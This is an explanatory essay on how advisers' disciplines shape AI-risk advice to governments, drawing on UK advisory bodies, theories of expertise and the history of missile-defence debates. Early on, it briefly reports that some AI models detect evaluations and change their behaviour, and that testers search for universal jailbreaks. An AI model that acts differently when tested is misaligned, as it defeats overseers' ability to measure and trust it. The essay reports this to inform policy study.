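# How scientists advising governments on AI risk shape the problems, evidence and success criteria they bring to policy

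## Who advises governments on AI risk, and which choices do they make?

Governments usually need help from people who understand a hazardous technology in order to manage it. A technical adviser is a scientist or engineer whose expertise a government draws on, as a panel member, official, witness or consultant. In artificial intelligence (AI), such advisers report what AI models can do and how often safeguards fail. They also help decide what the problem is, which evidence counts and what would count as solving it. Facts limit these decisions but don't fully determine them, so advisers who accept the same facts can still decide differently. One possible explanation is that physicists, computer scientists and economists have learned to look for different things. Mandates, politics, money and personal judgement could also explain the differences. The question is how much of the disagreement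 between advisers is due to their disciplines.

Much of the current advice concerns general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. (A model is the trained program, and a system is the product that a company builds around it.) The Australian Department of Industry, in *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), gives writing, coding, translating and generating images as examples. A program that only reads chest X-rays would fall outside the term. This breadth matters for advice because one model can concern several ministries at once, each with its own experts.

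Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so the models it covers change as developers release new ones. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, named Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the latest models that government scientists were testing, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In a cyber-security evaluation, testers might give a model access to a practice network, ask it to find and exploit a weakness, and record how often it succeeds over many attempts. Models succeeded at under 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50 per cent in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025 by Britain's then Department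 for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Testers also examine safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The time the same government team needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. Tendencies are harder to test than abilities. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

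### Four routes into government

Governments get technical advice on AI from international assessment panels, state testing institutes, standing science councils, and individuals who testify or work inside government for a time.

Assessment panels review existing research for many governments. The newest is the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Because the panel synthesises existing research, it depends heavily on what other researchers have chosen to study.

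A testing institute can fill such gaps with its own evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AI developers let it test models before release under voluntary agreements, so its evidence depends partly on what they agree to share.

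When AISI published that trends report, DSIT said it was not meant to make policy recommendations. Within a year the institute was much closer to policy. In November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that it believed AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. His office added, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. A body that both measures a risk and drafts the standard for managing it helps define success as well as collect evidence.

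Standing science councils have a wider brief and no laboratory. Britain's Council for Science and Technology, founded in 1993, advises the prime minister and Cabinet on questions that cut across departments. Under its *Terms of reference*, the prime minister appoints members from academia, business and finance for three-year terms. Ministers commission advice, members can suggest topics, and the co-chairs have discretion over the commissions. On 19 October 2026 the council wrote to Narayan that Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" with little power to shape the technology, according to CNA's *UK risks becoming 'AI customer' rather than creator, advisers warn*.

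A single adviser can have more direct access than any committee. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. She reported directly to him and to the science secretary, and split her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would leave both full-time posts at the end of September 2026. She would keep advising on AI security as the institute's vice-chair, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

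Secondment, a temporary posting into government, is a looser version of the same route. DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* describes a scheme in which AI specialists spend a year on public-service projects with $1 million from the technology company Meta, although these fellows build tools more than they advise on risk. Prime ministers can also telephone experts directly. Two days before he addressed the committee, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind. 10 Downing Street said he asked both men what they were seeing in their research and what governments should do. Both are trained scientists who lead companies that any resulting rules would bind.

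These routes overlap. For about a year, Leung was both the testing institute's head of technology and the prime minister's personal adviser, so agreement between the institute and the adviser would have been weak evidence of two independent judgments.

### Three choices and a mandate

Whatever the route, an adviser makes or inherits three choices. The problem definition is the statement of what is wrong, for whom and from what cause, which a policy then addresses. The selection of evidence is the decision about which tests, records and cases bear on that problem and how much weight to give each. The success criterion is the test of whether a policy or safeguard has worked. Advisers need not make these choices in order. A team that already has a good test of coding ability may define the problem as coding ability, because that is what it can measure.

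The two British letters of autumn 2026 show how differently bodies within one government can define the problem. The Council for Science and Technology was concerned about dependence on foreign technology and about British citizens and firms who might miss the technology's benefits. It recommended a single government lead on AI sovereignty, investment in skills, data and computing, and a study of whether Britain should have a publicly governed model of its own. AISI was concerned with control, and its staff wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The letters also imply different success criteria. The council would count more domestic capability as progress, but that capability would not ease AISI's main worry unless better safety techniques came with it.

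The two bodies have different mandates, so this contrast does not by itself reveal a difference between disciplines. A mandate is the written task that a government gives an advisory body, including what it may and may not consider. The council's terms of reference direct it towards national priorities, research capability and economic growth, while AISI's mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Each wrote roughly the letter one would predict from its instructions, regardless of who its members were. But the council may also advise on technological risks and on any matter it considers important, so it could have written about control.

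Mandates can also exclude a problem altogether. The UN panel may not assess military AI. When ministers gave AISI its present name in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech (DSIT, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). Another British panel, which advises the Government Digital Service on the state's own use of AI, takes a much broader view of what can go wrong. In *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, its chair, Jeni Tennison (2026), includes equity, democratic legitimacy and value for money in responsible AI, along with security and effectiveness.

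### One model, four advisers

An invented case helps to separate discipline from mandate. The answers in it are illustrative, not drawn from any survey or experiment, and real members of these professions might well reject them.

Suppose a developer gives a government early access to a new model. When testers show the model a description of a flaw in widely used software, it writes a working program that exploits the flaw. A minister asks each of four advisers what the government should do: a machine-learning researcher, a security engineer, a labour economist and a discrimination lawyer. The lawyer is a technical adviser only in a loose sense, but governments consult lawyers on the same decisions. All four accept the test result.

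| Adviser | What is the problem? | What evidence is needed? | What would count as success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | The model has a dangerous ability, and its safeguards may not contain it | Success rates over many runs, with safeguards on and off; results for earlier models | Skilled testers fail to get working attack code out of the released model within a set time |
| Security engineer | Organisations leave known flaws open for longer than an attacker now needs | Time taken to repair flaws; number of exposed machines; records of break-ins | Repairs arrive before attacks do, and the break-ins that still happen stay small |
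| Labour economist | The same ability can do work that people now do for pay, perhaps starting with junior programmers | Vacancies, wages and hiring by age and occupation, set against less exposed jobs | New entrants still find comparable work, and employers can still recruit defenders |
| Discrimination lawyer | Attacks, and the security checks that follow them, may fall harder on some groups | Who lost a service and for how long; wrongful lock-outs by group; complaints | No protected group bears a disproportionate burden, and people wrongly shut out have a remedy |

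Each row has some counterpart in British policy. AISI's timed search for jailbreaks comes close to the researcher's success criterion. The engineer's approach resembles the government's open letter to business leaders in spring 2026. By then AISI had found the model Mythos substantially more capable in cyber offence than any it had tested before. Yet ministers recommended the same steps as for traditional cyber threats, including a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials and a free early-warning service, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. The economist's concern appears in the plans for Leung's successor. EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, says the successor is to advise on frontier AI and prepare for AI's effect on jobs, especially those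 of new graduates. The lawyer's concern is relevant to a cyberattack that forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline in November 2026. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, though investigations were still under way. A count of attacks would not show that people who rely on benefits have more to lose from such an outage than others do.

The four answers partly complement each other, but a policy can meet one criterion and do little for another. If the developer trains its model to refuse every request for attack code, it meets the researcher's criterion. The engineer's problem still returns within months, because other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. AISI found that two recent open models matched the cyber performance of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If public services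 respond to the threat with stricter identity checks, break-ins might fall, which would satisfy the engineer, but the lawyer might find that the checks shut out disabled claimants more often than others.

The advisers would also have their evidence ready at different times. An evaluation can produce a number before the model goes on sale, but figures on graduate hiring or wrongful lock-outs can only come afterwards, perhaps years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait may leave society exposed. A minister who has to decide this month will probably rely on the evidence already available, and so on the problem definition that came with it, even if nobody has judged that definition to be the best one.

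The illustration assigns one answer to each profession, so it assumes what has to be shown. A machine-learning researcher who has spent years defending hospital networks might give the engineer's answer. Two economists might disagree about whether the model threatens jobs at all. Real advisers from different fields also tend to have different employers, funders and instructions, any of which could produce a disagreement that looks like one between disciplines. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) makes a case for scientist-led exchanges, but warns that some scientists bring their own political bias to the work and that policymakers can re-frame expert advice to suit their agendas.

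Discipline would convincingly explain advisers' choices if advisers from different fields, given the same mandate and facts, still differed in the ways their fields' methods would predict. It would be a poor explanation if advisers from the same field disagreed with each other, or if advisers from several fields came to make similar choices once they worked for the same institution.

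## How can an adviser's discipline shape the advice?

Scholars have described several ways an adviser's training could shape the advice. Peter Haas, a political scientist, asked how experts gain influence over governments that are unsure what to do. The sociologist Andrew Abbott studied how professions compete for the right to handle a problem. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, examined how advisory committees decide where science ends and policy begins. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, looked at disputes in which every side has sound science. They differ in how much weight they give discipline, and Haas gives it less than one might expect.

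### Experts and uncertain governments

In *Introduction*, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they share four things. They have common values, which give them a reason to act. They agree on what causes the problem and how a policy might change it. They share notions of validity, the tests by which they accept or reject a claim. They also have a common policy enterprise, a set of practices they apply to the problem because they believe doing so will make people better off.

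Specialists begin to gain influence when governments are uncertain. A government that learns of possible damage to the ozone layer cannot see the damage or easily estimate its consequences. Often a crisis has also upset established routines, and leaders may not know which policy would serve their political interests, so they turn to specialists. Haas argued that specialists supply an interpretation of how physical or social processes work and what would probably follow from each course of action, rather than guesses or raw data. Officials may then revise their idea of what their country's interests are. Specialists can also narrow the choice by explaining which options would fail, given their understanding of the causes. In time officials delegate work to them, and some specialists take posts in ministries or international secretariats, where they can keep their understanding of the problem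 in use after the crisis has passed.

Haas thought that some leaders seek expert advice to justify a policy they already want, or to have someone to share the blame if it fails. Even then, he thought, the experts might move policy in a direction the leaders had not intended. He wanted to explain experts' influence and left aside whether their advice was correct, so a community of experts that persuades a government may still be wrong.

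Haas distinguished epistemic communities from disciplines. Economists share methods and a body of knowledge but not political commitments, so he classed them as a profession. Keynesian economists, who do share such commitments, could form an epistemic community. This makes it hard to use his theory to measure how discipline affects advice, because when members of a community give the same advice, it could come from their training or from the values that brought them together.

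Haas cited more direct evidence about training from studies of professional staff in government agencies. These found that staff members' sympathy with an agency's mission depended partly on the field in which they trained, how specialised that training was, and their personal views. But he accepted that scientists inside a bureaucracy feel pressure from their institution, and that earlier research on American regulation had found that scientists had only slight and passing influence.

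Later research has done little to separate these causes. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticised most of it for concentrating on groups of scientists and on single cases. A single case cannot easily show whether people from another field would have advised differently. Even members of the same community may agree on little. Adler (1992) suggested that the experts behind nuclear arms control were several factions with some common ground against shared rivals.

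### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

*The System of Professions* (Abbott, 1988) analyses professional work as diagnosis, inference and treatment, backed by academic knowledge. In diagnosis, a professional classifies a confused human problem as a kind that the profession knows. Treatment is the action the profession prescribes for that kind of problem. Inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the right treatment is not obvious. *Uncertainty and the inconvenient facts of diagnosis* (Jutel, 2021) describes this ability to classify, reason and act as the key to a profession's claim to jurisdiction, meaning the recognised right to deal with a problem.

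Diagnosis, inference and treatment correspond roughly to an adviser's three choices. A diagnosis defines the problem, inference requires deciding which evidence matters and what it implies, and a treatment comes with an intended result, which provides a success criterion. The correspondence is not exact, since evidence already affects the diagnosis and Abbott was writing about professions in general, not government committees. But it suggests why the three choices tend to be made together. Once a ministry has accepted a profession's diagnosis, that profession's evidence and remedies will seem the natural ones to use.

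In the invented case of the model that writes attack code, a ministry that accepts only the security engineer's diagnosis will count repairs and break-ins. It may never collect figures on wrongful lock-outs, which would show what the engineer missed.

Competition also gives advisers a motive that plays a smaller part in Haas's account. A later review that shares the book's title, *The system of professions*, describes Abbott's professions as "locked in competition for jurisdiction over solvable problems". A profession whose diagnosis prevails can gain posts, budgets and prestige. An adviser who has spent a career finding security flaws will probably be sincere in seeing one, but an observer will find it hard to tell trained perception from professional interest because both lead to the same recommendation.

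### Where science ends, and whose science counts

Advisory committees rarely receive questions that science alone can answer. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Jasanoff studied scientists who advised American regulators, including the Environmental Protection Agency. A regulator might have to decide whether tumours in laboratory animals justify restricting a chemical. The answer depends on biology and on a value judgement about how much proof to require before acting.

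Advisers deal with these mixed questions by classifying some parts as science and leaving other parts to officials, a practice sociologists call boundary work. They must then defend this division, since companies, campaigners and the agency itself may want the line drawn elsewhere. If the others accept it, the judgments on the scientific side gain authority and become harder to challenge politically. An adviser's discipline can affect where they draw the line, because a field's habitual assumptions may seem to its members like plain science. A toxicologist may regard the usual way of extrapolating from high doses to low ones as a technical matter, while a statistician may see it as a choice that needs defending.

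The British government made a similar division when it said that the AI Security Institute's trends report was not meant to recommend policy. The institute had still chosen which AI abilities to test, so a minister reading the results would know more about those abilities than about harms it had not tested. Advisers can also differ in how openly they promote a policy, which Roger Pielke described as a choice between adviser roles.

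Sarewitz was more pessimistic about what good science can settle. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), he argued that a complicated problem can support several bodies of sound research, because each discipline studies different parts of it and produces facts that meet its own standards. Some of those facts fit particular values and interests better than others, so opposing parties can each find legitimate science for their side, and further research may give both more support. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, a plant geneticist can study how precisely a gene alters a plant while an ecologist studies how the gene might spread, and they can disagree about whether to grow the crop without either having made a mistake.

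Sarewitz therefore treated much scientific uncertainty as a lack of coherence between fields, which more data from any one field may not resolve. If he is right, a government should argue about values openly before it asks for more research. Haas was more hopeful. He recognised that politics tends to decide the outcome when experts split into factions, but he thought rival groups could test their beliefs and eventually converge. Which of them is right depends partly on the type of disagreement. Two laboratories that report different failure rates for the same model can compare their methods, but an expert on failure rates and an expert on job losses may agree on every figure and still recommend different policies.

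Sarewitz also suggested that competing disciplines may be causally linked to competing values. The influence could run in either direction. Studying ecology may lead people to worry about side effects, or people who already worry about them may choose to study ecology.

### Is AI safety a discipline?

The direction of cause is particularly hard to establish in AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers the field clearly a discipline, but uses the word for any recognisably cohesive community of researchers who study a subject. It acknowledges that some readers may reserve the word for fields with more institutional recognition, such as their own university departments. The work ranges from philosophical arguments about the goals of future AI systems to experiments on current models and proposals for regulation. A philosopher and a machine-learning engineer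 can both work in AI safety without having taken the same courses or learned the same methods.

What they share may be closer to what Haas described. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (First Monday, 2024), studied how the community formed and how it produces knowledge. They traced it to overlapping groups interested in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), in effective altruism, which is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and in longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. They then examined four sets of practices:

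- web forums and career advice, which bring in new members and direct them towards jobs;
- forecasts of when AI might reach particular abilities;
- research papers on making AI systems safer;
- prize competitions, which attract people and ideas to chosen problems.

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that recruitment and research support each other in the AI safety community. A student might join a reading group, learn from a forum which problems seem urgent, take a job at an AI company and then contribute papers to the same discussion. Members also work in universities and policy organisations, so their ideas can reach officials through several routes. The study is good evidence that moral conviction and technical work are closely connected in AI safety, but weaker evidence that this is unusual, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study neighbouring groups in depth, including AI ethics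 researchers who emphasise present harms.

On this description, AI safety comes close to having all four of Haas's elements: a moral concern, a view of what might cause catastrophe, its own places for testing claims, and a practical aim. This affects how to interpret its advice, because when AI safety researchers warn ministers about loss of control, their training may not be what led them to the warning. Many may have entered the field because they were already worried.

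How AI safety is defined also affects who gets to advise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions. The broadest, which they favour, includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and so covers bias and privacy as well as terrorism. A narrower one restricts the field to catastrophic risks from future systems. The third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards, estimates their likelihood and proposes ways to reduce them. They quote researchers and organisations whose definitions give priority to catastrophe, and argue that many people who endorse the broad definition in principle do not follow it in practice. Because they cite texts and did not survey the field, they show that the narrower usage exists but not how common it is.

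A government that adopts the catastrophic conception may not invite an expert on discrimination, and one that adopts the engineering conception may leave out a philosopher who studies whether capable systems would seek power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that governments instead consult people according to what they know about reducing harm, whatever the harm. They add that social and catastrophic harms can have the same technical origin. A language model may produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions, for example, because its training data contained both. This is a good reason for the two groups to talk to each other, but it doesn't settle which expert should get the last seat on a small panel. To compare a reduction in wrongful benefit decisions with a reduction in a small risk of disaster, the government needs a common measure of harm, and the disciplines may also disagree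 about what that measure should be.

Official documents also define AI safety differently. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) contrasts the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which included discrimination among the harms that safe systems should avoid, with a California bill concerned mainly with mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could meet one definition and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a loosely shared idea that lets different groups cooperate without agreeing on its exact meaning. But a minister who asks for "a safety expert" could get very different advice depending on who answers.

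AI safety researchers can reasonably answer the charge of insularity by saying that they built institutions outside universities because universities neglected their question. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until recently most academics regarded research on existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Federal funding agencies also had little interest in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Non-profit groups could publish faster and turn to donors who shared their concern. If this history is right, academics in the established disciplines also shaped the advice by deciding that the question was not worth studying.

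But neglect explains how the field began better than it explains how its researchers work now. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard University who studies the inner workings of AI models, described safety as a "super, super hot topic" among students. Some researchers still avoid conferences because even the fastest take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Krueger has also reported less flattering reasons, including that researchers already work with everyone they want to talk to and do not know how to write a machine-learning paper. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers rediscover existing methods. Transformer, which covers AI policy, has an interest in the subject because its primary funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of AI safety. Its article still criticises the field's researchers and funders, and warns that their close ties can make groupthink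 look like truth.

### The case for specialists

There is a good case that governments should want an adviser's discipline to shape the advice. If an adviser had no discipline, it would be hard to say why anyone should prefer that person's opinion to the minister's own. A minister who wants to know whether a bridge will stand should ask a structural engineer, and would learn little by averaging the engineer's answer with a sociologist's. The engineer's training is narrow because it concentrates on the ways that bridges fail. Other engineers can check the calculations, and the profession has corrected its methods after past collapses.

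A field's standards can also protect advice from financial and political pressure. Haas pointed to atmospheric scientists who stood by their findings on ozone even though these conflicted with their employer's immediate economic needs. He also mentioned C. Everett Koop, a United States surgeon general who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. These two examples show that removing a discipline's influence could give employers or politicians more influence over advice, though they cannot establish how often professional standards prevail.

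Machine-learning researchers may emphasise control because they understand AI systems best. They can recognise when a model has behaved well only because it detected a test, which an economist might easily miss. In that case, ministers would be right to accept the researchers' definition of the problem. A critic has to identify something relevant to the decision that the adviser's methods left out, not just point to the adviser's discipline.

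A method can fit a question well and still be a poor guide to which question the government should ask. Engineering methods suit many questions about the reliability of an AI system's parts, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harm from autonomous systems that pursue goals of their own. An engineer can say whether a bridge will carry the traffic, but engineering alone cannot tell a town whether to spend the money on a ferry. Specialists therefore have a stronger claim to be heeded once the problem is settled than while people are still deciding what it is.

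### What would show discipline at work?

If an adviser's discipline shapes the advice, people from different fields would give different advice even when they had the same question, facts and mandate. To test this, an investigator would choose participants with similar employers and funders and have them answer separately before any discussion, since members of a panel influence each other.

The investigator should also write down the expected differences in advance. For example, they might predict that economists will ask for a comparison group and security engineers will ask what an attacker could do next. Otherwise, it is too easy to attribute a disagreement to discipline after finding it. Scoring the choices of problem, evidence and success criteria separately would also help, because discipline could strongly affect which evidence people want but have little effect on what they think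 the problem is.

The size of the effect depends on disagreement within fields as well as between them. Suppose equal numbers of computer scientists and economists rate the urgency of a risk from 0 to 10. The computer scientists average 7 and the economists 5, with a standard deviation of 2 points inside each group. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is a common measure of spread. The variance within fields is 4. Each group's average lies one point from the overall average of 6, so the variance between fields is 1. The share of the total that goes with field is

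1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, or 20 per cent.

A two-point gap would look striking in a headline, yet four-fifths of the variation would lie among people in the same field.

Even if advisers' fields accounted for a large share of the differences in their advice, that would not prove that training caused those differences, because people choose their fields. An investigator could question students before and after their training, or check whether the gap between fields remained among advisers with similar values. The investigator could also repeat the exercise with a different mandate. If everyone's answers changed with the instructions and the gap between fields nearly vanished, the mandate would be the better explanation.

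Existing comparisons of views on AI risk often group people in ways that cannot show how discipline shapes advice. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three groups: those who warn of existential risk, those who want to accelerate AI, and critical scholars concerned with present injustice. They found that the groups differed sharply on what is wrong. However, they chose the groups by attitude to risk, so a computer scientist could belong to any of the three. They also analysed one text from each group and left professional background for later research.

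Governments seldom arrange anything like the full test, so most of the evidence comes from historical cases, in which advisers' mandates, employers and values vary along with their disciplines. Missile defence comes closer to that test than most cases, because physicists and computer scientists both judged whether the same kind of system could work. Rebecca Slayton traced their differences to "disciplinary repertoires", meaning the rules, codified knowledge and tools a field uses to assess a technology and win arguments about it.

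## Why did physicists and computer scientists judge missile defence differently?

A defence against long-range missiles has about half an hour to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and guide weapons to them. That takes sensors and weapons, which physicists know how to analyse, and a great deal of software. In the 1950s the American government's leading science advisers recognised that such a defence would need high-speed computers. But in *Arguments that Count* (2013), Slayton found that they had no way to analyse the risks of those computers, so they used physics to assess the radars and missiles. Advisers could not speak about software with similar authority until decades later, after computing had become a science.

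Slayton attributes the delay to the lack of a disciplinary repertoire. A physicist who doubts that a radar can detect a distant warhead can calculate the strength of the echo, and other physicists can check the result. For a long time, a programmer who doubted that a large program would work could offer little except experience of earlier programs that had failed. In a review of the book, *The problem of missile defence*, Webber (2014) adds that a repertoire helps experts draw the line between science and politics that Jasanoff studied. Without a repertoire, an adviser will find it harder to persuade officials that a worry is technical.

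### The Safeguard debate

In March 1969 President Richard Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of interceptor missiles meant mainly to protect America's Minuteman missiles from a Soviet surprise attack, but also to protect the population from a small Chinese attack. The first plan allowed for up to twelve sites, according to the history *Safeguard System*. The Senate came close to stopping it that summer, when Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in the critical vote, which was 51 to 50 according to Doty's *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice*.

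Several former presidential science advisers had testified against deploying missile defence. *Advising or Legitimizing*, an account of how officials used scientists in the dispute, describes the critics' technical objection that even Chinese missiles could easily get through, and their other objection that deployment was unnecessary and might start a new arms race. The debate increasingly focused on the technical objection, apparently because opponents hoped it would persuade members of Congress whatever their politics.

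Slayton devotes a chapter to software in the Safeguard debate, but warnings about software carried little weight. Parnas (1985) wrote in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that software specialists had known for 25 years, or since about 1960, that their programming methods were inadequate for large projects. But they had no accepted way to calculate how often an unwritten program would fail. Supporters of Safeguard could also reply that all large programs have faults at first and that programmers remove them by testing, as they had with most working software. And the critics probably felt little need to argue about software when they already had an argument about decoys that physicists could work out on paper.

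The physicists disagreed among themselves. The nuclear physicists Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner supported Safeguard as a first step towards a heavier system that would defend the whole population against a Soviet attack. Nixon had explicitly rejected that aim, so two of his best-known scientific supporters were judging the system by a criterion he didn't share.

A year later the administration wanted money for more sites, and a public quarrel began over the success criterion. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, told senators in June 1970 that he had consulted a committee of scientists under Lawrence O'Neill, which included opponents of Safeguard. He said he had told its members to put politics aside and ask only whether these components would do the job the department wanted, and that they had reported the equipment would.

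Two of the members, the physicists Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to the Senate subcommittee to deny that the committee had supported the department's case. Goldberger then testified that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", meaning that it made no sense from any direction. The report, which the Pentagon released in July, showed that the committee thought a more cost-effective defence of the Minuteman missiles was possible but had reached no consensus on defence against China.

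Foster's instruction favoured one answer, though it may have sounded neutral. By asking scientists only whether a system could do the job, an official could obtain a qualified yes and present it as an endorsement, even if the system was a poor way to do it. This part of the dispute had little to do with differences between disciplines, since Drell, Goldberger and Foster were all physicists.

The army finished only one Safeguard complex, in North Dakota. According to *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, it became operational in September 1975, Congress voted almost immediately to close it, and it was shut down within months. The complex never faced an attack, so nobody found out how its software would have behaved in one.

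### The physicists and Star Wars

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon gained the nickname Star Wars because its planners hoped to destroy missiles from space, perhaps with lasers or particle beams. Scientists disagreed about whether this could work, and the American Physical Society (APS), the physicists' professional body, set up its own study group.

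Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis (1987), in *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, summarised the results. The group estimated how much energy a beam would have to deliver to destroy a missile, allowed for losses on the way, and compared the answer with what existing devices could produce. An excimer laser, which produces ultraviolet light from an energised gas, shows the method. The group assumed that mirrors and the atmosphere would reduce the beam's energy by a factor of four. On that assumption a laser on the ground had to produce at least 100 million joules in a pulse or short train of pulses. The best single module had produced about 10,000 joules, so the shortfall was

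100,000,000 / 10,000 = 10,000, or four orders of magnitude.

Chemical lasers were closer, but still needed at least a hundred times more power. The group concluded that even in the best circumstances it would take "a decade or more" of intensive research to learn enough for an informed decision.

In Slayton's terms, this was an analysis of an idealised system. It showed what a laser would have to achieve even if everything around it worked. The physicists wrote that software reliability and overall complexity were important, but that they had not discussed either in detail. They also warned that testing would become more critical as a system grew more complex.

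The study's central estimate also went beyond physical law. Physicists can calculate an energy shortfall from measurements, but the time needed to close it depends on money, talent and luck. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* complained that the group had not substantiated its claims about time. The foundation favoured SDI, but those claims were the part of the study that the physicists' equations supported least.

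### How computing got a hearing

Between 1969 and the 1980s, computer scientists developed ways to divide a program into modules that hide their internal details from one another, and to write a precise specification for each module. Parnas, who had helped develop these methods, wrote that academics took the basics for granted by the late 1970s. He had also spent years applying the methods to a real navy program, which taught him how much they could achieve.

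In 1985 the Pentagon's Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) appointed the computer scientist David Parnas to a panel on the computing needed to manage a missile battle. His resignation letter of 28 June included eight short essays explaining why nobody would be able to trust the software.

He began with how software differs from other engineered products. A bridge or an amplifier mostly behaves continuously, so a small change in load or voltage produces a small change in how it behaves. An engineer can test a few points and infer the rest. A program moves between separate states, and one wrong character can change everything it does. Large programs have far too many states to test one by one, and they lack the repetitive structure that lets engineers check a computer chip piece by piece.

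Missile defence software would be even harder to make reliable. Programmers would have to make assumptions about warheads and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack. They could not predict which sensors and computers would survive. They could never test the system under realistic conditions, and the war would end before anyone could repair a fault. Parnas pointed out that military software normally becomes reliable through repairs in the field. For example, the navy flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and trucks used in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

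He did not offer a theorem. In *Disciplining Technopolitics*, Slayton observes that computer experts persuaded people by appealing to common sense, while physicists relied on the objectivity of their discipline's rules. Almost anyone who has used a computer can believe that a huge program will fail the first time, but computer scientists had now explained why in terms that other specialists could examine.

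| | Physicists | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Can a weapon deliver enough energy, accurately enough, to destroy a missile in the time available? | Can software coordinate the whole system in a battle that nobody has seen before? |
| Evidence | Physical laws, laboratory results and calculated requirements | Experience with earlier military software, the structure of the program, and the tests that are possible |
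| Success criterion | Each component reaches the required performance and survives attack | People have good reason to trust the system before its first real use |

Webber believes that the Reagan administration began to take notice of such arguments only when Parnas resigned. The Pentagon's own specialists probably noticed them earlier. Cimbala (2014), another reviewer, quotes Slayton's finding that software was the dominant computing challenge "from the very first Defense Department studies of Star Wars". One of those studies, led by James Fletcher, had already warned against designing the weapons first and adding the software afterwards.

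Contractors largely ignored the warning. The panel that Parnas had left found that contractors expected battle management to make up less than 5 per cent of the system's cost. But his resignation made the problem public, and in May 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported a significant probability that software problems would cause a catastrophic failure. By then even SDI's supporters had to argue about software, and the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* rejected the office's conclusion.

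### Computer scientists against each other

The rest of the panel, which became known as the Eastport Study Group, were mostly computer scientists, and they reached a different conclusion from much the same evidence. The group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) accepted that any program of this size would contain errors. Like Parnas, the group did not expect artificial intelligence, automatic programming or mathematical proofs of correctness to solve the problem. They also judged that the designs contractors had shown them were not feasible. But they thought industry could develop adequate software within several years if SDIO chose a different design.

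The group proposed making the parts of the system depend less on each other. If every satellite needs complete, up-to-date information from all the others, one error can spread everywhere. The group calculated that in certain cases, such as preventing two satellites from shooting at the same target, tight coordination improved performance by only about 20 per cent. Without tight coordination, engineers could test small parts and infer how the whole system would perform. The group compared this with offensive missiles. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can estimate how a larger number would perform, because one missile's failure doesn't generally cause another's.

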